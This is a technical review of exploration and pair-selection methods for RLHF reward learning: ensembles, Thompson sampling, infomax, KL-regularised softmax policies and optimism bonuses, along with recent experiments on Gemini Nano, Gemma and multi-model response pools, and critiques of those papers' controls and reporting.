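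Suppose two prompts each have a comparison between a table and a prose answer. A single network gives the table a 50% chance on both. An ensemble has two equally plausible networks, one of which gives the table 80% on both prompts and the other 20%, so its average is also 50%. Both models have a loss of 0.69 on any one label. If raters provide five labels on each prompt and choose the table in eight of the ten, the single network's joint loss is ten times 0.69, or 6.9. The ensemble's is 5.7, because the network that gives the table 80% fits the labels well. In effect, the ensemble uses the earlier labels to predict the later ones.

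The test uses only two comparisons, repeated at random to make up the ten labels. *Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2022) explains why with a bag of coins, each with an unknown bias. A model that gives every toss a 50% chance of heads, whatever came before, is correct about any single toss, but it can never learn which coin to bet on. Ten tosses of ten different coins would not reveal this defect, because one coin's result gives no information about another's, so the test has to toss the same coins repeatedly.

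A test with only one coin would have the opposite fault. It would give a perfect score to a model that treated all coins as the same coin, although that model would be useless for choosing between them. With two coins, the test can detect both kinds of bad model. Osband and colleagues call the method a heuristic and note that one could design a model that passes it but predicts larger sets poorly.

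Osband and colleagues compared seven ways of training networks on ten real datasets, including handwritten digits and small photographs. Once tuned, the methods did not differ significantly in marginal loss but differed greatly in joint loss. Those with low joint loss had also done well in earlier bandit experiments. An ordinary ensemble made much worse joint predictions than one whose members each included a fixed random network to keep them different. Ten networks trained without something similar may not give useful uncertainty estimates.

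The 2024 ensemble had a much better joint loss than the single network, so its disagreements were informative, as infomax and double Thompson sampling require. But the joint loss doesn't show that these disagreements raised the win rate. A single network treats every label as independent of the others, so it will have a worse joint loss whenever there is much epistemic uncertainty to represent.

The similar marginal losses are better evidence against the idea that the ensemble predicted better, though they don't rule it out. Marginal loss is an average over many comparisons, while the win rate depends on a single response out of 100. Two reward models can have the same average loss but differ in how often they overrate the response they score highest. The paper also doesn't report which selection rule was used to collect the 40,000 labels, or give a comparison at 3,000 labels, where the tenfold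 saving appears.

Infomax provides another partial check. It used the same kind of ensemble but finished far below double Thompson sampling, so having an ensemble was not enough for the best result. Double Thompson sampling improved as the number of networks grew, with little further gain beyond ten. This result is less helpful because a larger ensemble improves both the average prediction and the estimate of uncertainty.

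The most useful control would be softmax selection on the ensemble's average score. The advantage of double Thompson sampling would come from averaging if this control did as well, and from using the disagreement to pick pairs if it did no better than ordinary softmax selection. Dwaracherla and colleagues don't report this run, although they had the ensemble and needed only to change the selection rule. They also don't say whether the passive runs used one network or ten, so averaging may account for part of the tenfold saving.

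Using uncertainty to choose pairs probably explains much of the gap between double Thompson sampling and softmax selection, but how much is unknown without that control.

### A formula without exponentials

The pseudocode for infomax, Algorithm 5 in the paper, leaves the exponentials out of the Bradley–Terry formula and prints $R/(R+R')$. For scores of 0.5 and −0.4, the Bradley–Terry probability is 71%, while the printed formula gives 5, which isn't a probability. If the lower score is −0.49, the printed formula gives 50. A program that followed it literally would choose pairs mainly because their scores nearly cancel. If the experiment used such a program, we couldn't judge infomax by its poor later results.

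The error is most likely only in the write-up. The conference version by Dwaracherla and colleagues has the same formula, but the paper's training loss includes the exponentials, as does the 2026 follow-up by Asghari and colleagues. Infomax's strong start also suggests that the program used the right formula, since a rule that picked pairs using the wrong formula would be unlikely to learn so quickly.

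Infomax had another small disadvantage. To estimate the variance of each preference, it drew 30 networks at random from an ensemble of ten. Thirty such draws have a 37% chance of missing at least one network, and the others appear in unequal numbers. Using each of the ten networks once would have given the ensemble's exact variance with a third of the computation.

### A simulated rater and a fixed language model

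The simulated rater follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Every response has a true score, the rater's preferences never form a cycle, and the noise in each label is independent of the others. The reward models were built on the same assumptions, so they had the right form. Human raters may tire, interpret the instructions differently, or respond to qualities that one score can't capture. An ensemble fitted to their labels could give poor uncertainty estimates, which would harm double Thompson sampling more than softmax selection.

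The same simulator also judged the final responses, so the experiment measures how fast each rule learns the simulator's preferences. If the simulator favors long answers more than people do, a reward model that picks up this preference quickly will get a higher win rate. The simulator and the reward models also come from the same family of language models, so the simulator's preferences may be easier to learn from Gemini Nano's embeddings than those of real people.

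Dwaracherla and colleagues made the simulator much larger than Gemini Nano so that its preferences would be too complex for the reward model to copy easily. This makes the test harder and more realistic, but it doesn't introduce errors that only people make.

Keeping Gemini Nano fixed made the task easier, because the training and evaluation responses came from the same language model and the reward model never had to score a new style of writing. In ordinary RLHF, fine-tuning changes the responses and can push them towards whatever the reward model scores too highly. A rule that collects labels for uncertain responses might be more valuable there, or the uncertainty estimates might become less reliable as the responses move away from the training data. Dwaracherla and colleagues expected the advantages of efficient exploration to extend to reward models that involve retraining more of the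 underlying language model, but left how to do this to later work.

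## Sampling from the policy in training: theory and the 2026 Gemma experiment

In the 2024 experiment, Gemini Nano stayed fixed, and a separate softmax step selected from the responses it had written. Online RLHF instead trains the language model while raters are still comparing its responses. The penalty that keeps the trained model close to the original then leads to softmax exploration even without a separate selection step.

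### How a KL penalty turns the policy into a softmax

A language model trained only to maximise the reward model's score can drift into odd text that exploits the reward model's mistakes. Engineers therefore subtract a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy $\pi$ has moved from the base model $\pi_0$. For one prompt, the objective is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)},$$

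where the second sum is the KL divergence and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best policy, define

$$\pi_r(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y} \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Taking logarithms gives $r(y) = \beta\log\big(\pi_r(y)/\pi_0(y)\big) + \beta\log Z$. If we substitute this for $r(y)$ in the objective, the terms with $\pi_0$ cancel and leave

$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_r).$$

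The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so $\pi_r$ is the best policy.

This is the softmax formula with $\beta$ as the temperature and the base model's probabilities as extra weights. Sampling from $\pi_r$ is therefore softmax exploration over every response the base model could write. If A, B, C and D from the earlier example were the only possible responses and the base model wrote each a quarter of the time, the best policy at $\beta=0.5$ would write them 55%, 37%, 7% and 1% of the time, as in the earlier table. If the base model wrote D 70% of the time and the others 10% each, D's share would rise to about 7%.

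Softmax selection with $\tau=\beta$ approximates the same distribution when the $N$ candidates come from the base model. On average, a response $y$ appears $N\pi_0(y)$ times among them. The rule picks each copy with probability $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ divided by the sum of all $N$ exponentials, which is close to $NZ$ for large $N$. Multiplying the average number of copies by this probability gives approximately $\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}/Z$.

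The approximation can need many candidates to be accurate. Suppose 1% of the base model's responses are tables that score three points more than everything else, and $\tau$ and $\beta$ are both 0.5. The best policy would write a table 80% of the time. A softmax draw from 16 candidates produces one only 14% of the time, because most sets of 16 contain no table. This rises to 54% with 100 candidates and 79% with 1,000.

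Training the policy and also applying softmax selection to its responses results in less exploration than doing either alone. The exponents add, so $\beta=0.5$ and $\tau=0.5$ together act like a temperature of 0.25.

In practice $\beta$ is often much lower. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, cite 0.01 to 0.02 as the best values for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant model. At 0.02, a one-point lead in reward would multiply a response's odds by $e^{50}$, or about $5\times10^{21}$. Training has to stop long before it reaches such a policy, so the formula predicts the direction of training better than its result.

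Engineers choose $\beta$ to limit the damage from reward-model errors, but this choice also sets the exploration temperature. The exponent again contains only a point estimate of the reward, so if the reward model underrates tables, a policy trained on it will write fewer of them and raters will see fewer.

### One-sided labels and the reward range

The simplest form of online RLHF asks raters to compare two draws from the current policy. Chen, Chen and colleagues (*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, 2025) call this passive exploration because it relies on the policy's own randomness. They point out that all earlier guarantees for online RLHF, with or without active exploration, need a number of labels that grows exponentially with $R_{\max}$, the range of the true rewards.

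The trouble comes from the flat ends of the logistic curve. For small errors,

$$\text{error in the reward difference} \approx \frac{\text{error in the preference probability}}{p(1-p)}.$$

For two equally good responses, an error of 0.0001 in the probability corresponds to an error of 0.0004 points. If one response leads by eight points, the same probability error corresponds to 0.3 points. The factor that converts probability error to points grows roughly like $e^{d}$ for a lead of $d$ points.

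Suppose one response scores eight points higher than a weak opponent and another scores nine points higher. The opponent wins about once in 3,000 comparisons with the first and once in 8,100 with the second. Comparing each response only with this opponent would take about 41,000 labels per response to tell the two apart at two standard errors. Comparing them directly would take fewer than 20, because the better one wins 73% of the time.

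Leads this large are plausible for questions with a single correct answer, where raters nearly always agree. Some published methods take the second response from the base model, which Chen and colleagues argue is bound to work poorly. As the policy improves, it wins almost every comparison, and the labels no longer show how to improve it.

Their remedy, SE-POPO, runs in $K$ stages, where $K$ is $R_{\max}$ rounded up. In each stage, the first response comes from the policy in training and the second from a fixed sampler. The sampler is the base model in the first stage and the policy from the end of the previous stage after that. Training adds a bonus for reward functions under which the policy would often beat the sampler.

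If the sampler starts eight points below the best response, the labels can't locate that best response precisely, but they can find one that wins 95% of the time, which means a lead of three points. With that as the new opponent, the remaining gap is five points, and another such stage reduces it to two. Chen and colleagues prove that once a response leads its opponent by no more than one point, its shortfall in reward is at most $20R_{\max}$ times its shortfall in win probability. The exponential factor then disappears. The number of labels needed to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward is of order

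$$\frac{d\,R_{\max}^{7}}{\varepsilon^{2}},$$

apart from logarithmic factors, where $d$ is the number of features in an assumed linear model of preferences.

Ignoring the other factors, $R_{\max}^7$ is smaller than $e^{R_{\max}}$ only when the range exceeds about 21.5 points (or is close to one). At 21.5 points, the worst response would beat the best about once in two billion comparisons. The theorem shows that exponential growth is avoidable, contrary to what earlier researchers had suspected, but it doesn't guarantee that fewer comparisons are needed at ordinary ranges.

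Chen and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds, with a reward model as the rater. On held-out prompts, SE-POPO reached a win rate of 73.3%, compared with 72.4% for ordinary iterative DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, a public benchmark that corrects for response length, SE-POPO scored 40.1 and iterative DPO scored 36.1. SE-POPO's responses were slightly longer, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the bonus.

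A separate test with iterative DPO supports their point about opponents more directly. After three rounds, the win rate was 91.2% when both responses came from the current policy and 89.4% when one came from the base model. The average rewards differ more, at −0.02 and −2.63 respectively. These two numbers seem to be swapped in the table, because the paper's main results give −0.02 for ordinary DPO and the text describes the base-model version as the one that barely changed.

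### Optimism bonuses and the pairs they produce

SE-POPO belongs to a family of methods that put optimism into training. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) introduced one of the best known, XPO. Ordinary training picks the reward function that best fits the labels. An optimistic method also gives credit for how well a policy could do if that reward function were true:

$$\hat r = \arg\max_r \Big\{ -\text{loss}(r) + \alpha\Big[\max_\pi J(\pi) - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{cal}}}\,r(y)\Big]\Big\}.$$

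Here $J$ uses the reward function $r$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the optimism. If two reward functions fit the labels equally well, the method favors the one that gives an untested response a high score. The policy then generates that response, and raters' labels show whether the high score was correct.

The last term subtracts the average reward under a fixed calibration policy $\pi_{\text{cal}}$. Labels determine only the differences between scores, so without this term, adding a constant to every score would raise the bonus without worsening the fit to the labels. XPO builds the bonus into DPO, and the general version of *Exploratory Preference Optimization* can take rival responses from a mixture of all earlier policies.

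Li and Yan show that this kind of optimism can lead to the wrong comparisons. Their first example has three responses, with true rewards of 1 for $a_0$ and 0 for $a_1$ and $a_2$. The calibration policy usually picks $a_0$. Raters compare two draws from the current policy, as in the VPO method, and the first draws are uniform.

With probability 4/9, the first pair doesn't include $a_0$, so the labels contain no information about it. The bonus favours reward functions under which the policy scores much higher than the calibration policy. The easiest way to get such a function is to give $a_0$, the calibration policy's most likely response, the lowest possible score. The new policy therefore almost never writes $a_0$, and raters keep comparing $a_1$ with $a_2$. As in the earlier example with C, no number of labels on those two can show that a third response is better than both.

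Li and Yan prove that, with at least 16% probability, the policy stays at least half a point below the best for $\tfrac12 e^{r_{\max}/\beta}$ rounds, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest score the learner considers possible. If $r_{\max}/\beta$ is 10, that is about 11,000 rounds.

Taking the second response from the base model would prevent this failure but can cause another. In their other example, the base model nearly always writes a response with a reward of 0, while two rare responses have rewards of $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\max}-2$. Both rare responses beat the common one nearly every time, so the labels don't indicate which rare response is better. They prove that this weak-opponent problem, which Chen and colleagues also describe, can last exponentially long.

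Li and Yan's replacement compares a draw from the current policy with one from the previous policy and uses the current policy for calibration. The opponent improves along with the learner, and the labels bear on the difference about which the bonus is optimistic. They prove that regret grows like

$$T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)},$$

with only polynomial dependence on the other quantities. At $\beta=0.02$ the exponent is 0.505, close to the usual square root, and at $\beta=1$ it is two thirds. The theorem covers a bandit with a fixed list of responses and no prompts, and the bound contains the square of the number of responses. For a language model that number is astronomically large, so the useful part of the result is the advice on which pairs to compare.

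### DEPO, a bonus based on past comparisons

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, measure uncertainty from the comparisons already collected. Their method, DEPO, represents each pair by $\psi$, the difference between the two responses' feature vectors. The features are hidden states of a frozen language model, averaged over the response and compressed to 512 numbers. The uncertainty of a new pair is

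$$b = \gamma\sqrt{\psi^{\top}V^{-1}\psi}, \qquad V = \lambda I + \sum_{s}\psi_s\psi_s^{\top},$$

where the sum runs over past comparisons, $\lambda$ is a small constant and $\gamma$ sets the scale. Like the last-layer estimate that Cercola and colleagues use, it shrinks as comparisons that vary in the same features accumulate.

$V$ gives every comparison full weight, even one whose winner was almost certain, whereas the Fisher information would weight each by $p(1-p)$. DEPO's regret bound compensates with a worst-case factor of $e^{O(S)}$, where $S$ bounds the size of the reward differences, so it still depends exponentially on the reward range. The theorem's improvement is a smaller regret from exploration when past comparisons cover many directions in feature space.

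The theoretical algorithm adds a bonus $b$ to the estimated reward difference and computes an optimistic win probability from the sum. Zhang and colleagues trained a version that applies the bonus only to past pairs. For those pairs $b$ is a fixed number, so it can affect training only by moving a pair to a steeper or flatter part of the logistic curve. In the objective as printed, the bonus term pushes up the probability of past rival responses, and uncertainty strengthens this effect only for responses that the policy already makes less likely than the base model does.

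DEPO uses the same base model, prompts and training rater as Chen and colleagues' experiment. These are the results after three rounds:

| Method | Win rate, held-out prompts | Win rate, AlpacaEval prompts | AlpacaEval 2 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 72.5% ± 0.7 | 91.2% ± 0.5 | 36.1 ± 0.6 |
| XPO | 72.9% ± 0.6 | 91.6% ± 0.4 | 38.2 ± 0.7 |
| POPO | 73.2% ± 0.5 | 92.4% ± 0.7 | 40.1 ± 0.7 |
| DEPO | 74.1% ± 0.5 | 92.8% ± 0.4 | 41.6 ± 0.6 |

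DEPO comes first in every column, but its lead over POPO (here, the method of Chen and colleagues) is about the size of the error margins. All 24 win rates and average rewards for DPO, XPO and POPO in the first two rounds match those that Chen and colleagues had already published, apart from rounding. New training runs would be unlikely to reproduce them so closely, so the comparison may partly use copied figures.

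Zhang and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model, treating whichever of two programs passed more tests as the winner. The share of easy problems solved rose from 56.1% to 62.5% with DEPO and to 57.6% with ordinary DPO. On medium problems, it rose from 3.8% to 18.8% with DEPO and to 14.5% with DPO. DPO therefore achieved most of DEPO's gain on medium problems but little of it on easy ones.

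### Guarantees for greedy sampling

Other theorists argue that none of these bonuses is necessary. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, prove that regret grows only like $\log T$ with a plain point estimate of the reward. Their "greedy" algorithm samples the first response from $\pi_r$ for the current reward estimate, which is softmax exploration, rather than always choosing the top response. It samples the second response from the base model and refits the reward function to all the labels after each round.

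They measure regret by the KL-regularised objective. From the derivation above, a policy built on an estimate $\hat r$ falls short of the best policy by

$$\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\hat r}\,\|\,\pi_r) \approx \frac{1}{2\beta}\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat r - r),$$

where the approximation holds for small errors. An error one tenth as large costs one hundredth as much. Squared errors typically shrink in proportion to $1/t$, and summing $1/t$ over $T$ rounds gives $\log T$. In an ordinary bandit, a small error can make the learner choose the wrong arm outright and lose the whole gap.

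The penalty also prevents the learner from reducing any response's probability to zero. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, every optimal policy gives each response a probability between $e^{-1/\beta}$ and $e^{1/\beta}$ times its probability under the base model.

The proof assumes that the true reward function belongs to a known, finite set and that the learner finds the exact best fit within it. (Wu and colleagues note that standard methods extend the result to infinite sets.) The regret bound is of order

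$$e^{1/\beta}\,d\,\log(N_{\mathcal R}T/\delta),$$

where $N_{\mathcal R}$ is the number of candidate reward functions, $\delta$ is the allowed chance of failure, and $d$ measures how often new comparisons can still be surprising after the earlier ones. The factor $e^{1/\beta}$ is 2.7 at $\beta=1$, about 22,000 at 0.1, and $5\times10^{21}$ at 0.02.

Wu and colleagues ran their simulation at $\beta=1$ with six possible responses. Greedy sampling had only slightly higher regret than optimism. The simulation can't show what happens at the much lower values of $\beta$ that practitioners use.

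A team that uses its reward model to pick the best of several responses needs only the right response to rank first, even if the policy's other probabilities are still wrong. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) defines "temperature-zero regret" as the reward lost by returning the reward model's top response, and proves that the total regret stays below a fixed limit however long training continues. In simulations with six responses and $\beta$ between 1/3 and 1, this regret fell to nearly zero well before round 100.

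The theorem requires the best response to every prompt to beat all others by some minimum margin, under every reward function the learner considers. Kang defends this requirement by arguing that users can't reliably notice very small differences. But a language model can usually word its best answer in several equally good ways, which leaves no margin. His simulation met the requirement for the true rewards because the program searched through 47 random problems for one with a large enough margin.

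The fixed limit also contains a factor of $e^{8B/\beta}$ for pairwise comparisons, where $B$ is the largest absolute reward. With $B=1$, the factor is about 3,000 at $\beta=1$ and 26 billion at $\beta=1/3$. A companion theorem for labels collected entirely on the base model's responses has no such factor. Kang's bounds give no reason to think that sampling from the improving policy beats passive sampling.

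### Do the results conflict?

| Source | What the learner has to achieve | Source of the second response | Exponential factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Match the best KL-regularised policy | Base model | $e^{1/\beta}$, for rewards in [0, 1] |
| Kang | Rank the best response first | Current policy | $e^{8B/\beta}$ |
| Chen and colleagues | Maximise reward, with $\beta$ close to zero | Earlier policy, replaced in stages | None in $R_{\max}$ |
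| Li and Yan | Match the best KL-regularised policy | Previous policy | None |
| Zhang and colleagues | Win as often as the best policy against the sampler | Recent policy | $e^{O(S)}$ |

These theorems are compatible. A guarantee of $\log T$ regret describes how regret grows with $T$ when $\beta$ is fixed, and it allows a very bad start. With $1/\beta=10$ and all other constants set to one, the bound of Wu and colleagues is $22{,}000\log T$. The learner can lose at most one point of reward per round, so the bound is uninformative until about round 276,000. Li and Yan's failure of 11,000 rounds would not violate it.

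Assuming that rewards lie between 0 and 1 also avoids the problem Chen and colleagues raise. The best response then beats the worst at most 73% of the time, so every label is informative. If the range were $R$ instead of 1, $e^{1/\beta}$ would become roughly $e^{R/\beta}$.

Li and Yan's examples also don't prove that greedy sampling fails. Both concern methods with an optimism bonus, and in the first example the bonus itself causes the problem. Wu and colleagues' scheme would sample $a_0$ from the base model in about a third of the rounds.

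For a team with a low $\beta$ and a limited label budget, the guarantees for greedy sampling are too weak to be reassuring. The evidence for optimism isn't strong either, because the measured gains are small and come from only three rounds of training. The best-supported advice is to compare the current policy's response with an opponent response of similar quality once the policy has moved well beyond the base model. Both the theory and the sampler test favour this.

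### Gemma with random and uncertain pairs

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari et al., March 2026) uses an ensemble's uncertainty to choose which of the policy's responses to compare, instead of adding an optimism bonus to the policy's training objective. The language model was a 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma, Google's open model family. The simulated rater was a reward model built from Gemini 1.5 Pro, and there were 200,000 training prompts.

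In the online runs, the current policy wrote 16 responses to each prompt, choosing each word fragment from the five most likely ones. The plain online version sent two of the 16, picked at random, to the rater. The policy had already been trained towards high scores, so this is the kind of exploration the derivation describes. The formula doesn't fit exactly, because Asghari and colleagues penalise distance from a moving average of recent policies, not from the base model. If every update fully optimised this penalised objective with the same scores, $k$ updates would multiply the base model's probabilities by $e^{kr/\beta}$, which is softmax exploration with a temperature that falls as training goes on.

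The uncertainty-driven version added 100 small networks to the reward model and sent the rater the pair whose predicted preference varied most among them. This method is infomax, which performed much worse than double Thompson sampling in 2024. The follow-up doesn't compare the two or test softmax selection over the 16 candidates. Infomax may suit the new setting better because the policy improves during training. In 2024, infomax could use labels on poor responses that a fixed model kept producing, but an improving policy produces fewer of them.

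Asghari and colleagues give an example in which the prompt asks whether a comment about drinking water is positive or negative. The pair of responses with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral." Choosing pairs at random will sometimes waste a label on two wordings of the same answer. But they computed these variances before the networks had seen any comparisons, so the variance reflects how differently untrained networks respond to the two texts, and infomax at that stage is mostly a way of choosing responses that differ.

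The uncertainty-driven version needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the win rate that offline RLHF reached with 200,000. Offline RLHF collected all its comparisons from the base model. Both win rates were measured against the base model on 1,000 new prompts.

### Separating online training from uncertainty

The tenfold saving combines the gains from moving online and from using uncertainty, so uncertainty accounts for only part of it. Asghari and colleagues plot the plain online version between offline RLHF and the uncertainty-driven version. They describe both gains as enormous but don't give separate numbers for them in the text.

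The step from offline to online training changes more than the freshness of the responses. For its policy updates, the online version also uses the highest- and lowest-scoring of the 16 responses, while the offline version uses random pairs. It trains on a second batch of 64 prompts for every batch that raters label. And it adds what Asghari and colleagues call an "affirmative nudge", a small positive number $\varepsilon$ in the training signal:

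$$P(y\succ y') - \tfrac12 + \varepsilon.$$

The update raises the probability of $y$ when this signal is positive and lowers it when it is negative. If $y$ wins with probability 0.9, the signals for the two responses are 0.4 and −0.4 without the nudge, and 0.45 and −0.35 with $\varepsilon = 0.05$. Without the nudge, performance collapsed after some number of batches unless the learning rate was lowered, which also reduced performance. Part of the "online" gain therefore comes from stabilizing online training.

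The comparison between random and uncertain pairs better isolates the effect of pair selection. Better averaging by the ensemble may explain part of the 2024 result, but it can't explain this gain, because both online versions update a point estimate in the same way. The 100 extra networks leave the shared language model inside the reward model unchanged and affect training through the pairs they select. The point estimate has a larger final stage in the uncertainty-driven version, but Asghari and colleagues found that this change didn't help the other methods.

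Pair selection can still help in two ways. The reward model may learn more from the labels. The policy update also uses the queried pair, and two clearly different responses may give it a stronger signal than two paraphrases. Choosing the two most dissimilar responses might provide some of the same benefit without an ensemble.

The saving is in labels rather than computation, since the online versions generate 2,048 responses for every 64 labels, or 32 per label. The ensemble adds less than 5% to the reward model's parameter count.

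These results are also relevant to XPO and DEPO, which build optimism bonuses into DPO without a separate reward model. Asghari and colleagues tried updating the policy directly from comparisons, and their best version improved on offline RLHF but did much worse than online training with a reward model. They didn't test the optimism bonuses, so it is unknown how XPO and DEPO would compare at this scale.

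### The thousandfold projection

The abstract also claims that a million labels with the new method would match a billion with offline RLHF. This is an extrapolation. No run used more than 200,000 labels. Asghari and colleagues fitted the curve

$$w(n) = 1 - \tfrac12\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

to the win rates of each method, with separate values of $a$ and $b$, and extended both curves.

On such curves, the saving grows as a power of the number of labels. For it to rise from tenfold at 20,000 labels to a thousandfold at a million, the exponent $b$ must be about 2.2 times as large for the new method as for offline RLHF. If the true ratio of the exponents were 1.5, the saving at a million labels would be about 70-fold, and if the exponents were equal, it would stay at tenfold.

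The formula also assumes that both methods would eventually win every comparison. If either levels off below a 100% win rate, as all four curves seemed to in 2024, the projection fails. The offline half of the claim extrapolates 5,000 times beyond the data, and checking it would cost a billion dollars at a dollar per human label.

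## Two 2026 studies in which random pairs matched or beat active selection

Uncertainty-driven selection needed far fewer labels than its baselines in the Gemini Nano and Gemma experiments, but two other studies found much less benefit. Melikidze and colleagues tested infomax and double Thompson sampling on a varied pool of responses from 30 language models, and neither clearly beat random pairs. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested another active rule during online training and found no consistent gain.

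### A pool of responses from 30 language models

Melikidze and colleagues took about 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. Models with between 0.5 billion and 671 billion parameters answered them. An ensemble of 20 small networks on top of a frozen 4-billion-parameter reward model supplied the scores and uncertainty estimates. The ensemble trained on the new labels after every 64 prompts.

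The judge, a large language model, scored each response from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following. The response with the higher average won. The same pair would always get the same label, unlike with the simulated rater in 2024, whose labels had random noise.

The researchers used the ensemble only to choose pairs. To test each finished dataset, they trained a new reward model and a DPO model, both starting from the same 8-billion-parameter language model. They tested the reward models on RewardBench 2, which covers areas such as factual accuracy, mathematics and safety, and the DPO models on four other benchmarks. The table gives the gains over the starting model, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the judge's average scores for the responses in each dataset.

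| Selection rule | Reward-model gain | Mean gain after DPO | Score of preferred response | Score of rejected response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | +0.278 | +0.046 | 4.52 | 3.56 |
| Infomax | +0.297 | +0.016 | 3.67 | 3.16 |
| Double Thompson sampling | +0.224 | +0.023 | 4.86 | 4.58 |
| DRTS | +0.312 | +0.127 | 4.75 | 1.97 |
| DeltaUCB | +0.339 | +0.120 | 4.71 | 2.11 |

DRTS and DeltaUCB are new rules for choosing pairs with a large difference in quality. Melikidze and colleagues treat a difference in results as significant if it is at least 0.02 for reward models or 0.008 after DPO. For reward models, Infomax beats random pairs by 0.019, just under the threshold, while double Thompson sampling is clearly worse than random. After DPO, Infomax and double Thompson sampling are both clearly worse than random.

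The comparison favoured the active rules, because the researchers tried 12 combinations of settings for each one and chose the best by its benchmark scores, while random selection had no such settings. Across repeated runs, RewardBench 2 scores had a standard deviation of 0.025 for DRTS and 0.011 for DeltaUCB. With that much noise, the best of 12 equally good settings would beat their average by roughly 0.02 to 0.04 through luck alone. This could account for infomax's lead over random pairs, although double Thompson sampling lost to random pairs despite having the same advantage.

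It could also account for part of the new rules' lead. Over five runs, DRTS averaged +0.277 and DeltaUCB +0.282 for reward models, about the same as random pairs in the table. DeltaUCB's figure in the table is five standard deviations above its five-run average. That is too large a gap to be chance, so the repeated runs probably used different settings. The evidence that these rules improve reward models is therefore weak. But after DPO, the five-run averages were +0.114 for DRTS and +0.101 for DeltaUCB, more than twice the gain from random pairs.

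For reward models on three further sets of prompts, infomax beat random pairs on two and lost on the third by 0.054. Double Thompson sampling did worse than random pairs on all three, though once by only 0.004. After DPO, both rules did worse than random pairs on all three sets.

### How DRTS and DeltaUCB choose a pair

DRTS stands for double reversed Thompson sampling. It works as follows:

1. For each response, take the ensemble's average score and form a range around it, one or two standard deviations either way.
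2. Draw a random number from each range and select the response with the highest number.
3. Draw new numbers and select the response with the lowest.
4. If both steps select the same response, repeat step 3. After a set number of failures, pick the second response at random.

In this study, double Thompson sampling works the same way but selects the highest number both times. Unlike the 2024 version, which drew whole reward functions, it does not account for the tendency of similar responses to have related errors.

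DeltaUCB has no random step. For every ordered pair, it subtracts the bottom of the second response's range from the top of the first's, then selects the pair with the largest result. This is the pair with the largest gap that is plausible under the model.

In the earlier example, A scores highest, D scores lowest and C's score is uncertain. DRTS with ranges of one standard error compares A with D 69% of the time, C with D 17% and A with C 14%. DeltaUCB always includes C, because A against C and C against D tie for the largest plausible gap, at 2.6 points. If C's standard error fell to 0.1, both rules would always choose A and D.

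A is almost certain to beat D. By the earlier measure of expected information, DRTS gains only about 0.07 bits per label in this example, compared with 0.11 for passive sampling. DRTS is a poor way to learn the four scores, so its success with DPO needs another explanation.

### Why a weak opponent can make a better lesson

Melikidze and colleagues based their rules on the hypothesis in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025). It holds that a language model can improve by learning the difference between two responses, even if it can already write something at least as good as the better one. Training the model to prefer the better response to the worse one can lead it to write better responses than either, whereas training it to copy the better response would not help and might make it worse.

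Geng and colleagues first tested this by counting the bold section headings in each response. Their 3-billion-parameter Llama model wrote 5.9 headings on average. When they trained it to copy responses with three headings, the average fell to 4.4. When they used DPO to train it to prefer three headings to two, the average rose to 81, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the preference reduced the average to 1.1, and pairing responses with equal numbers of headings left it almost unchanged.

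The effect on general quality was much smaller. Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to prefer its own responses to those of a 3-billion-parameter model raised its average score on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 64.3. Training it to copy its own responses lowered the average to 62.7. In a larger test, Geng and colleagues paired responses from a 3-billion-parameter model with those from a 1.5-billion-parameter one, and the resulting model matched the published Tülu 3 model on 11 benchmarks. The Tülu 3 recipe had used responses from far larger models and about $10,000 worth of labels from GPT-4o.

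How DPO works helps explain this. At the start of training, the model is identical to the reference model DPO compares it with, so every pair's update gets the same weight, 0.5. Each update makes the model more likely to write whatever distinguishes the preferred response from the rejected one. Two excellent answers may differ only in their choice of examples or the order of their points, and over thousands of pairs most of these updates cancel out. When a good answer is paired with a poor one, the difference is usually accuracy or relevance, so the updates add up.

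This may seem to contradict the earlier result that Fisher information is highest for a near-tie. That result treats the score difference itself as the unknown. Suppose instead that the unknown is how much weight to give to a single feature, quality, and that the true weight is one. For two responses that differ by $d$ points, the information about the weight is

$$d^2\,p(1-p), \qquad p=\sigma(d).$$

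The information rises from 0.02 for a gap of 0.3 points to 0.20 for one point, peaks at 0.44 for 2.4 points, and falls to 0.28 for four points. Comparing nearly tied responses reveals little about their quality because they hardly differ in it, and when the gap is very large, the model could have predicted the label.

Uncertainty estimates may matter little for the new rules. Melikidze and colleagues also tested a rule that had the judge score all 30 responses and paired the best with the worst. Without any exploration, this rule gained 0.318 for reward models and 0.111 after DPO, about the same as DRTS. DRTS and DeltaUCB have a practical advantage because the judge needs to assess only two responses per prompt.

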